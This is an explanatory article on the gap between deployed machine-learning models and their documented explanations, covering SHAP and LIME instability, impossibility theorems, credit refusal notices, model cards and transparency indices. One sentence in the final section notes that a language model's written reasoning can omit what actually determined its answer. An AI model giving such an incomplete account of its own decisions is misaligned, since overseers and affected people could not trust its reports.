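# Who answers for the gap between a deployed model and its documented explanation

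## What is the gap between a deployed model and its documented explanation?

Lenders, employers and hospitals increasingly rely on machine-learning models that nobody can read in full. When someone asks why such a model gave a particular result, the organisation usually answers with a simpler account, such as a list of influential factors or a short summary of test results. The gap is the difference between what the deployed model does and what a reader can learn from that account. An accurate but incomplete account can still leave the reader with wrong expectations about the model's next decision.

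In US consumer credit, for example, a lender that turns down an applicant must state its principal reasons in an adverse action notice. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of this rule, requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not say how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

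*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a sample refusal letter that a language model wrote for one case in a public German dataset of loan applications. The letter puts the applicant's credit risk at 70%, above the 25% limit for approval. It lists the length of the loan first (48 months, compared with an average of around 18 for approved applicants) and then the balance of the checking account. It also mentions credit history as a point in the applicant's favour.

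A letter like this involves a model, an explanation and a document. The deployed model is the exact model version that produced the refusal, together with its settings and surrounding rules. It includes the 25% limit and would include any blacklist or override, since real systems usually wrap business rules around the prediction, as *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out. The explanation came from SHAP, a separate program that gave each factor a share of the result. The document is the letter itself, which the language model wrote from the SHAP figures. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* rates the letter as fully faithful, with every value, sign and rank correct. But those checks compare the letter with the SHAP list, so a letter could pass all of them even if the list misdescribed the model.

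### The common types of explanation

A surrogate explanation is any simpler account of a model given in place of a full description. Many surrogate explanations are also post-hoc, meaning they are computed for an existing model without changing it.

SHAP is probably the best known of these. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs a separate "explanation model", which they define as any interpretable approximation of the original. SHAP shows how far each input feature moved one prediction up or down from an average prediction. The calculation has to treat some features as absent, so it fills in their values from a sample of other cases, called the background data.

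*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around one case. The program makes many altered copies of the case, runs the complex model on each, gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and fits a short linear formula to the results. The formula shows which features matter, and in which direction, for cases close to the original.

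A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result if everything else had stayed the same. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example: the lender refused you a loan because you earn £30,000, and would have approved it if you had earned £45,000.

A model card describes a model as a whole. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page record of the model's intended use, its version and its test results, ideally broken down by group. A system card is the longer equivalent for a frontier AI system.

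A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to test whether they can read some property from it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because the probe and the model are trained separately and for different tasks (Belinkov 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge caution about what can be concluded from the presence of information in a network.

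### Three sources of the gap

The most obvious source of the gap is that an explanation only approximates the model, sometimes badly. The error is hard to measure for a complex model because nobody knows the true importance of each factor. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) avoids this problem by using a "glass-box" model, which is simple enough to give the exact importance of every factor directly. A general-purpose version of SHAP approached that model's true ranking only slowly as the sample grew. Agreement, where 1 means identical order, was 0.72 with 25 sample cases and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed near 0.63 whatever the sample size. The paper reports that LIME also missed roughly half of the ten most important factors, though its overlap score of 0.45 implies about four in ten. These figures describe importance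 across a whole population, so they do not carry over directly to one person's refusal letter.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the case of "Alice", a refused loan applicant, to show how explanations of a single decision can differ. A first SHAP run ranked the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the loan duration highest. A second run, with the same model and application, ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. The two lists share no factors, yet either could have gone into her refusal letter. The paper calls this explanation multiplicity, meaning that one decision has several valid but different explanations. Some of the variation is sampling noise, and some comes from using different background data, which changes the comparison and therefore the question being answered.

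More computing would make Alice's list more stable, but even an exact calculation can mislead when it is shortened to a few reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example using a relative of SHAP that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for adverse action notices. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points by themselves, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the joint effect evenly, 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the credit-use figure was a reporting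 error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues show that a rule that always names the factor whose correction would help most also fails. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing one alone changes nothing, so the rule would name neither. They also find that three standard tests of fidelity (how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour over a stated range of cases) can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. So "accurate" has no single meaning until someone specifies what the explanation is for.

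A different problem arises when the explanation is true of the deployed model but also of many other models. The £45,000 sentence would be correct for a model that approves everyone who earns that much or more. It would also be correct for a model that approves at £45,000 but, through some quirk of its training, refuses at £50,000. An applicant who gets a large pay rise therefore can't tell from the sentence whether the lender will approve them.

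Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this intuition into a test. The test starts with all the models that could have produced the prediction and keeps only those that would also have produced the explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original, not merely smaller. They prove that, by this standard, SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, and counterfactuals are not informative about smooth functions in general. Both become informative if the reader also knows, for example, that the tree is shallow or that the model's output cannot change too quickly. A list of SHAP values therefore needs an accompanying statement about the model. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) adds that no single simplified explanation can stay faithful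 under every change in the data. A modest shift towards rare cases, where the explanation was already wrong, can expose the error even while the model performs as well as before.

Finally, the document may describe a different version from the one in use. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) observes that major updates to a model rarely lead to matching updates in its documentation. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own AI models and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests is the one in the safety documents. This does not show that any of the nine serves something other than what it tested. But a company can change the standing instructions, the content filters or the routing between models without changing the public name. One DeepSeek model name covered ten documented releases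 over nineteen months.

The same thing can happen inside a lender with no outside supplier. If the credit department lowers the approval limit from 25% to 20% on a Monday, the deployed model is new that day, even if the card still lists 25%.

These problems need different fixes, often by different people. Better sampling would help Alice but would not correct the £45,000 sentence, and neither fix matters much if the document describes last year's model.

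### Who uses an explanation, and for what

| Party | In the loan case | Main uses of an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maker (the EU AI Act's "provider") | The company that develops or supplies the scoring model | Finding errors, improving the model, showing that it is safe |
| Operator (the Act's "deployer") | The lender | Checking that a result is plausible, justifying it to customers |
| Affected person | The applicant | Understanding the refusal, contesting it, changing the outcome next time |
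| Supervisor | A bank or consumer regulator | Checking that the operator follows the rules |
| Court | The court that hears a claim | Establishing what happened and who is responsible |

The three uses for the affected person come from Wachter and colleagues, who argue that none of them requires explaining the model's internal logic. But Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that explanations of this kind, in their current form, could satisfy the EU AI Act. The disagreement is partly about whose needs count. One true sentence about income may be all the applicant wants, but a supervisor would learn almost nothing from it about how the lender treats other applicants.

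European law makes a similar distinction. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, find that people who make or receive a decision need an account of that decision, while product safety and product liability call for an account of the whole model. Courts may need either, depending on the dispute. In the Dun & Bradstreet case on automated credit assessment, for example, the EU's Court of Justice had to consider what an applicant can demand.

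The parties' interests also conflict. Martens and colleagues list greater acceptance of the system among the purposes of explanation, which gives an operator a motive to choose carefully which true statements to share. In one of their examples, a lender tells a woman that she would have received the loan if she had earned more, held her job longer and asked for a smaller amount. It withholds another counterfactual, that the model would have approved her if she had been a man. Several counterfactuals usually hold for the same refusal, so whoever picks one has considerable power over what the applicant can contest.

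### Three senses of answering

"Who answers for the model?" can mean who gives reasons for what it did, who has a legal duty concerning it, or who pays when it causes harm. People often treat these as one question, but the answers can be different parties. In the loan case, a software supplier's program may generate the reasons, but the lender must disclose the actual principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues note that a 2026 change to the US credit rules left this notice requirement in place. However, when several lenders send their notices through a third party, the CFPB does not hold a lender liable for that party's mistake if the lender supplied accurate information on time and kept reasonable procedures to prevent such mistakes.

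Fresz and colleagues describe company directors who act on a model's recommendation. The directors remain responsible for the decision and must compensate the company if they breached their duty of care and the company lost money. An applicant who spent a year fixing the wrong entry in a credit file would need some other claim to be compensated, against the lender or perhaps the model's maker.

Simplifying a model to explain it is not in itself a wrong that someone must answer for. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. But a reader cannot take in hundreds or thousands of weighted features, so sending credit applicants the full model would not help them understand a decision. Fresz and colleagues separate correctness (whether the explanation conforms to the model) from completeness (how much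 of the model's behaviour it captures). An explanation can be correct but far from complete, and US credit guidance in effect encourages this by discouraging lenders from giving more than four reasons for a decision.

Somebody still chose which reasons to send, which background data to use and when to update the card. When the omitted information turns out to matter, as with the credit-use figure that the applicant never thought to check, the open question is which party must answer for it, and in which of the three senses.

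## Why can one explanation fit many different models?

A list of SHAP values, like the sentence about earning £45,000, can be true of several models that would treat the next application differently. This is so even when the program calculates every value exactly, though rushed sampling makes the problem worse. A model with only two features can show why.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP takes its formula from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a joint payoff among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP the players are the input features, and the payoff is the difference between one applicant's score and the average score.

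The program first has to decide what the model would output if it knew only some of the features. Call the model f and the set of known features S. The coalition value, in the version that Hwang and colleagues use, is

v(S) = average of f(applicant's values for the features in S, background values for the rest)

where the average runs over the background data. With no known features, v is the average score on the background data. With every feature known, v is the applicant's own score.

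The program then measures what each feature adds. In a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i is added to S. The first bracket weights that change by the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when features are added one at a time in random order. So φᵢ is the average change in the score from adding feature i, over all possible orders.

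Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a score additively among features satisfies three conditions. The attributions and the average score must add up to the applicant's score. A feature that is missing from the input must get an attribution of zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its attribution must not fall. This is a good reason to prefer SHAP, which uses this division, to an improvised importance score. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that different models will give an applicant different lists of attributions, so the applicant can't rely on it to infer the model from the list.

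### Two models with the same SHAP values

Suppose a lender uses two yes/no features, high debt and short credit history, and all four combinations are equally common in the background data. Model A's risk score is the average of the two features, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Model B scores 1 when the two features are equal and 0 otherwise. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.4.

| Applicant | Model A | Model B |
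| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither problem | 0 (approve) | 1 (refuse) |
| High debt only | 0.5 (refuse) | 0 (approve) |
| Short history only | 0.5 (refuse) | 0 (approve) |
| Both problems | 1 (refuse) | 1 (refuse) |

Take an applicant with both problems. Each model scores this person at 1 and refuses the loan. SHAP needs four coalition values for each model:

| Known features | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
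| None | (0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.5 | (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.5 |
| Debt | (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 |
| History | (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features, debt can join first or second, and the formula weights each order by 1/2. The Shapley value of high debt is therefore

Model A: ½ × (0.75 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.75) = 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25

Model B: ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0 + 0.25 = 0.25

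The two features play identical roles within each model, so short history also gets 0.25 in both. The totals are also correct, since 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. An applicant refused by Model A and one refused by Model B would receive the same explanation.

The applicant would need opposite advice depending on which model the lender uses. If the applicant only pays off the debt, Model A's score falls to 0.5 and the lender still refuses, while Model B's score falls to 0 and the lender approves. If the applicant also waits until the credit history is longer, the lender approves under Model A but refuses under Model B.

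SHAP does compute figures that distinguish the two models, but the difference is lost when it averages them. When only the debt is known, the expected score is 0.75 in Model A and 0.5 in Model B, because debt by itself raises the average score in A and leaves it unchanged in B.

Other models fit the same explanation too. For any number t between 0 and 0.5, a model can score 1 for both problems, t for exactly one, and 1 − 2t for neither. Every such model has an average score of 0.5 and gives this applicant 0.25 for each problem. Model A has t = 0.5 and Model B has t = 0. At t = 0.35, fixing either problem or both would get the loan, which differs from the advice under A or B.

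One explanation can fit many models because it usually contains fewer numbers than the model has outputs. A model with d yes/no features has 2^d outputs, one for each combination, while a SHAP explanation of one decision has d + 1 numbers, including the average. With two features, that is three numbers for four outputs. With ten, it is 11 numbers for 1,024 outputs, so many models will fit any given explanation unless the reader knows something else about the model. The numbers in each explanation add up to that applicant's score, so a supervisor who saw the explanations for all four types of applicant in the two-feature model could reconstruct every output, but a refused applicant sees only one explanation.

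### The impossibility theorems

Suppose someone reads "0.25 and 0.25" and has to say whether paying off the debt alone would lead to approval. The right answer is yes for Model B and no for Model A. Any fixed rule gives the same answer for both models, so it is wrong for one of them. If the reader instead answers yes with probability p, they are right about B with probability p and about A with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so across the two models the reader is right half the time on average, the same as with a coin toss.

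*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that one explanation can fit many different models for any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and a baseline score. A linear method can explain a model that is a sum of simpler parts by explaining each part and adding up the results. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

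The theorems also need some assumptions about the models and the question. The class of possible models has to be moderately rich, so that a model can behave one way near the applicant and another way further off. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The question has to be about behaviour near the applicant, and some of the comparison data has to lie outside that neighbourhood. Because the attributions depend on both regions, a change in one can cancel the effect of a change in the other. In the two-feature example, lowering Model A's score for having exactly one problem from 0.5 to 0 raises each attribution from 0.25 to 0.375. Then raising the score for having neither problem from 0 to 1 returns each attribution to 0.25.

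Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to practical tasks, including recourse (finding which change would get the applicant a better outcome) and checking for spurious features (ones the model should not rely on). A compliance officer cannot conclude from a SHAP value of zero that the model ignored a feature, as a small, contrived example shows. Suppose a model scores 0.6 for neither problem, 0 for high debt only, 0.3 for short history only and 0.5 for both, with the same background data as before. For the applicant with both problems, the SHAP value for debt is ½ × (0.25 − 0.35) + ½ × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0. Yet paying off the debt would lower the score from 0.5 to 0.3 and turn the refusal into an approval.

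The theorems show what can go wrong with some model in a rich class, but not how often it goes wrong with the models that lenders actually use. They also do not apply to linear models. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If the lender had told the applicant that the model was a weighted sum, the applicant could have divided each SHAP value of 0.25 by that difference (1 − 0.5 = 0.5), found a weight of 0.5 for each feature, and recovered Model A exactly. One extra sentence about the type of model would therefore have ruled out Model B, as the results of Günther and colleagues suggest.

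A model's slope at the applicant's position can also show the effect of very small changes, but paying off a loan is a larger change. Anyone with access to the model, including the lender, can test whether paying off the debt would help by changing that one input and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues find that once the task is clearly defined, repeated queries of this kind can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. The lender can easily run them for any refused applicant, but applicants usually can't run them themselves.

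### Equally good models

A validator who tested Model B would quickly reject it, because it refuses people with little debt and a long credit history. Ordinary testing removes many bad models, but it usually leaves many good ones that the explanation fits.

Researchers call a group of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several witnesses give coherent but incompatible accounts of the same event. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, place two models in the same set if their results on every chosen performance measure differ by no more than the tolerance for that measure. The size of the set therefore depends on which measures the developer chooses and how strict the tolerances are. Nobody can list every member for a realistic model, so researchers usually retrain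 from different random starting points and keep the models that fall within the tolerances.

The underlying condition is underspecification, which means that several models can fit the data and the training objective equally well. Suppose that in a lender's records every applicant with high debt also has a short history, and every applicant with low debt has a long one. Model C uses only debt and scores 1 when it is high. Model D uses only history and scores 1 when it is short. Both models give the same score to everyone in the records, so no test on those records can separate them. But if someone with high debt and a long history applies, the lender would refuse them using C and approve them using D.

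SHAP's output here depends on how it treats absent features. If the program mixes the applicant's known values freely with background values, as in the formula above, then for an applicant with both problems SHAP assigns 0.5 to debt and 0 to history for Model C, and the reverse for Model D. Lundberg and Lee's own definition averages only over cases that match the applicant on the known features, and they treat free mixing as an approximation that assumes the features are independent. Under their definition, each flag determines the other, so debt and history each get 0.25 for both C and D, the same as for A and B. Model C's explanation then assigns 0.25 to credit history, which the model doesn't use.

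Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches the importance of the features in the model, a stable one stays the same when the developer retrains the model, and a complete one puts every pair of features in some order. When two features are correlated, feature 1 will matter more in one good model and feature 2 will matter more in another. A complete ranking has to put one of them first. If it is also stable, it puts the same one first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

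Their practical example uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in typical lending data. Across 20 retrainings, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68%. These rankings describe a feature's importance across the whole model, so the 68% is not the share of refusal letters that would change.

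Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP importances of at least 25 separately trained models, which reduces the rate of reversals below 1% but leaves interchangeable features tied. Averaging is a good way to learn about the task, but it has a more serious drawback for accountability. If a lender deploys one of the models and reports the average over all of them, the explanation is stable but does not describe the particular model the lender used on Alice.

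Retraining on the same records may still understate the problem, because the outcomes in those records depend partly on chance. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying appears in the data only as having repaid or not. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) estimates how predictions would change if chance had produced different outcomes. The method trains a model, uses its predicted probabilities to draw new outcomes for the same people, retrains on those outcomes, and repeats. The variance in one person's predictions across the retrained models shows how much that person's score depends on chance. This variance is often higher for some groups than for others, and is probably high for people with few similar cases in the data. The method assumes that the first model's probabilities are roughly right, as a lender that deploys the model already does, and the paper acknowledges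 that its estimates are biased in general.

### How often the top reasons change

Hwang and colleagues measured in the most detail how much this matters for individual decisions. They used four datasets: German Credit, Give Me Some Credit (a US-style credit-scoring competition dataset), census data on income in Virginia, and a small medical dataset on diabetes. They trained five types of model on each: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (which adds up many small trees), a standard neural network, and the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. They gave SHAP 100 background cases, a number widely used in the official SHAP tutorials.

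The researchers tested two sources of change separately. In one test, they retrained the model with different random seeds and kept the explanation program's settings fixed. In the other, they kept the trained model fixed and reran the explanation with five different seeds for drawing the background cases. Five runs give ten pairs of explanations per person, and the researchers counted how often the explanations in a pair disagreed.

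On the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, retraining generally caused more disagreement, which makes sense if a few hundred records leave a lot of room for different models. On the two large datasets, rerunning the explanation caused more. A lender with plenty of data may therefore find that its explanation program is a bigger source of instability than its model. The FT-Transformer had the highest rates of disagreement on rerunning:

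| Dataset | People | Features | Pairs with different top three | Pairs with different leading feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| Virginia income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

The model and the person are the same within every pair, so none of this disagreement comes from the decision itself. On Give Me Some Credit, the five runs did not all agree on the most important feature for 67.7% of people, which can't be explained by the third and fourth features swapping places. A more sophisticated way of choosing the background cases reduced that figure only to 62.0%. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, the top three differed in roughly 80% of pairs.

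Most of the comparisons behind the credit figures concern people whom a lender would probably approve rather than send a refusal letter, because only 6.7% of the people in Give Me Some Credit fell seriously behind on their debts. The researchers also could not fully control which feature combinations the program tried, so they do not attribute all of the disagreement to the background cases.

The case of Alice, the refused applicant in the first section, is more worrying in one respect, because the model put her probability of being a bad risk at 0.94. No two of her five explanations had the same top three features. Savings, checking account status, credit amount and credit history each reached the top three in three of the five runs, and her number of existing credits ranked from second to eleventh. But she is an extreme case, since the typical applicant in the same dataset had three features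 that appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

A confident prediction can have an unstable explanation because confidence depends on how far the score is from the borderline, while the ranking of features depends on the gaps between their attributions. If six features all push Alice's score up by similar amounts, small changes can reorder the reasons for her refusal without reversing it. Hwang and colleagues found that explanations of uncertain predictions generally varied more. On Give Me Some Credit, however, several models showed the reverse pattern, probably because the average predicted risk there is already low. If the average is about 7% and the model gives someone a 2% risk, the ten features' attributions have a net total of only five percentage points, so tiny errors can reorder them.

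Small numerical distances are misleading for the same reason. Suppose one run gives four features 0.050, 0.048, 0.046 and 0.044, and the next gives them 0.044, 0.046, 0.048 and 0.050. The standard (Euclidean) distance between the two lists is only about 0.009, but the order has reversed. Hwang and colleagues compared the distances they observed with those between randomly generated explanations. For ten features, their formula gives a lowest threshold of about 0.125, far above 0.009. By that measure almost none of the pairs disagreed, even on Give Me Some Credit, where half of the pairs had different top three features. A vendor could truthfully report that its SHAP values are numerically stable while the reasons in the letters keep changing.

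A larger background sample removes much of this disagreement. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 cases cut the top-three disagreement on Give Me Some Credit from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training cases reduced it to roughly zero. On German Credit, disagreement remained at about 9% to 13% for the neural networks even with the full background, because 16 features have 65,536 combinations and the program tried only 1,024 of them. The original run on Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours for 9,000 people on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. If running time grows in proportion to the background, 1,600 cases would take under three minutes per person. That is slow for research on thousands of people, but it is hard to see as an excuse for using a smaller background when preparing a letter that may affect whether someone gets a mortgage.

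Some models can be explained without sampling combinations. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* used a version of SHAP for tree-based models that computes exact Shapley values for a given background. A lender that uses XGBoost can do the same, and rerunning the program on the same background should then give the same answer.

One common shortcut replaces the background with a small number of representative points. This greatly reduced the variation between runs, but it also changed the explanations, because they rest on a different comparison group. On Give Me Some Credit, between 78% and 90% of them (depending on the model) had a different top three from an explanation computed with the full training data. For the decision tree the figure was 89%, compared with 6% for a plain random sample. Exact computation doesn't solve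 the problem of retraining, or that of Models A and B, whose identical values were already exact.

Retraining affects other kinds of models too. *Signal or noise?* examined neural networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks trained on the same data with different seeds all performed well, but the average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. It was 0.57 even for recognising a normal rhythm, where few parts of the signal should matter.

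### Disagreement between methods

Researchers noticed that SHAP disagreed with other methods before anyone measured how much it disagrees with itself. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

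Sometimes both explanations in such a case are correct. Suppose every £1,000 of debt adds 0.01 to a risk score, and the average applicant owes £20,000. For someone who owes £15,000, a method that reports the local slope gives debt a positive value, because more debt would raise the score. SHAP gives it −0.05, because this person owes less than average. The two methods measure different things, and a reader who sees only a plus or minus sign can't tell which one it reflects.

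Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on criminal-justice data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse on text, where each word is a feature. They also showed researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked them which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

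But in the same study, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images divided into larger patches, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. On the tables, some pairs of slope-based methods consistently agreed, while others consistently did not. So the amount of disagreement depends a lot on the task, particularly on the number and type of features. These results are from 2022 and the models were small even then, so the exact rates matter less now than the reason for them. Agreement is also limited evidence that the explanations are correct, because two methods that share an assumption about absent features can agree and both misdescribe the model.

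Another mistake is to treat an explanation of the model as a finding about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and identified 150 that used them. In 42% of those, the authors drew conclusions about the data, for example about what makes hotel guests satisfied or which smartphone features customers prefer. In the debt example, an analyst who took the −0.05 to mean that debt lowers risk would have the relationship backwards.

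Ragodos and colleagues tested the practice on simulated data, where they knew the true effect of each feature. They chose easy conditions, with a linear relationship, independent features and a model that predicted well. SHAP and LIME still typically failed to match the true effects, often getting even the direction wrong, and they did worse as the number of features grew. Dividing each SHAP value by the distance from the average, the same step that recovered Model A, helped. Averaging explanations over several accurate models also helped, but combining SHAP with LIME did not. They concluded that explanations like these can suggest hypotheses about the data but cannot confirm them.

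*Explainable AI needs formalization* describes a related problem with variables that have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model cancel out noise in another variable. SHAP, LIME and several other methods give these variables some importance. This can be right as a description of the model, since the model does use them. But a lender would be wrong to tell an applicant that "people like you default more often because of this".

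### Tests on credit models

Most of these experiments use public datasets and free software, which leaves open whether commercial tools do better on realistic credit models. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested this for FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, with researchers at Stanford. Seven companies applied their tools to the same credit models, which the team had trained on a representative sample of US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features. The team also ran open-source tools, including SHAP and LIME.

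They judged the tools by fidelity, consistency (whether different tools identified the same drivers) and usability (whether the information helped someone do a particular job). The jobs came from US regulation: giving reasons for a refusal, looking for unfair effects on protected groups, and checking how the model copes with changing economic conditions. In each area, some tools found relevant information about the model's behaviour, but no tool or approach did best in all three. These results are more encouraging than the theorems alone would suggest, but consistent with them, because the theorems allow a method to work well on particular models and tasks. To establish that its explanations are adequate, a lender therefore has to show that the tool it bought works for that model and that purpose, not just name the tool.

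Finding the right features did not always help companies make the credit models fairer. In a shorter paper from the same project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) report that two of the companies' proposals removed the features that the tools had identified as driving differences between groups. The resulting models were not significantly fairer and were noticeably worse at predicting who would repay. Automated searches, which built many alternative models and measured the fairness and accuracy of each, did much better.

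## What do model cards, probes and a model's own account leave out?

SHAP's top reasons can change between runs, but a model card stays the same until someone edits it. An operator can also train a probe, or read the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. All three are useful, but a card covers only what its writer tested, a probe can pick up information that the model never uses, and written reasoning can omit what determined the answer.

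### Model cards

Mitchell and colleagues posted their proposal for model cards in 2018 and presented it at a conference in 2019. They wanted people to compare models on fairness as well as accuracy, and they hoped the cards would help regulators work out what to ask. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the original card had nine sections, which covered topics such as the training data and any foreseen risks. The proposal included two finished cards, one for a smile detector and one for a toxic comment detector. Each model does one narrow job, so a page or two could cover most of what a user needed to know. That is much harder for a language model that people use for tasks as different as answering tax questions and writing poetry.

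Most published cards are short. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of 2 million models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, had a card. The median card was about 238 words long, which leaves little room for nine sections. Many of these models are variants of others and may have few users, so the figures probably understate how well widely used models are documented. *Learning From the Best* (2026) gives median card lengths of 451 words for the most downloaded models and 483 for the most liked. Of the 18 popular cards it examined closely, 12 had an explicit section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. The other six did not, although they were for some of the best-known models on the site.

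Model cards tend to cover technical details most fully. Of the 100 Hugging Face cards that *AI Transparency Atlas* reviewed, more than 90% covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing requirements. Roughly 60% listed unsuitable uses, and only about 20% included anything on interpretability.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers far more models, about 98,000, but with a cruder method. The researchers used software to extract a machine-readable list of each model's ingredients and properties. They found training datasets for 39% of the models, technical limitations for 17%, a safety risk assessment for 10% and a statement of intended use for none. The software almost certainly missed statements of intended use, given how many of the popular cards had such a section, and it may have missed other information too, which would make the other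 percentages too low.

A more complete model card is only weak evidence of a better model, so an operator choosing between two models should be careful not to treat good documentation as a sign of quality. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected the cards of 500 models by hand and found only a weak positive correlation between a card's completeness and the model's performance. Yet *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an earlier survey of about 32,000 cards, found that cards have a moderate effect on how often people download a model.

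### What the large AI companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major AI companies on 100 indicators, each covering whether the company discloses a particular fact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

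The fall overstates how much less the companies disclosed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. The 2025 average also includes companies the index had never scored before, such as xAI. Still, some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

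No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests whose results it publishes. This omission affects almost every number on a model card, because a model that has seen the test questions can score well without being able to answer new ones. The companies usually published test results for capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds that the makers of frontier models rarely publish results on responsible AI benchmarks, which cover areas such as fairness and privacy.

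A high score on the index doesn't prove that a company's statements are accurate, or even that it has the information. If a company doesn't know how much energy its training used because a cloud supplier holds the figure, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier. That is reasonable for an index of openness, and it at least gives the reader someone to ask. After the team sent out its first results, the companies clarified or corrected their disclosures, and their scores rose by almost ten points on average. A customer who reads only the published card, without months of emails to the maker, will probably learn less than the final scores suggest.

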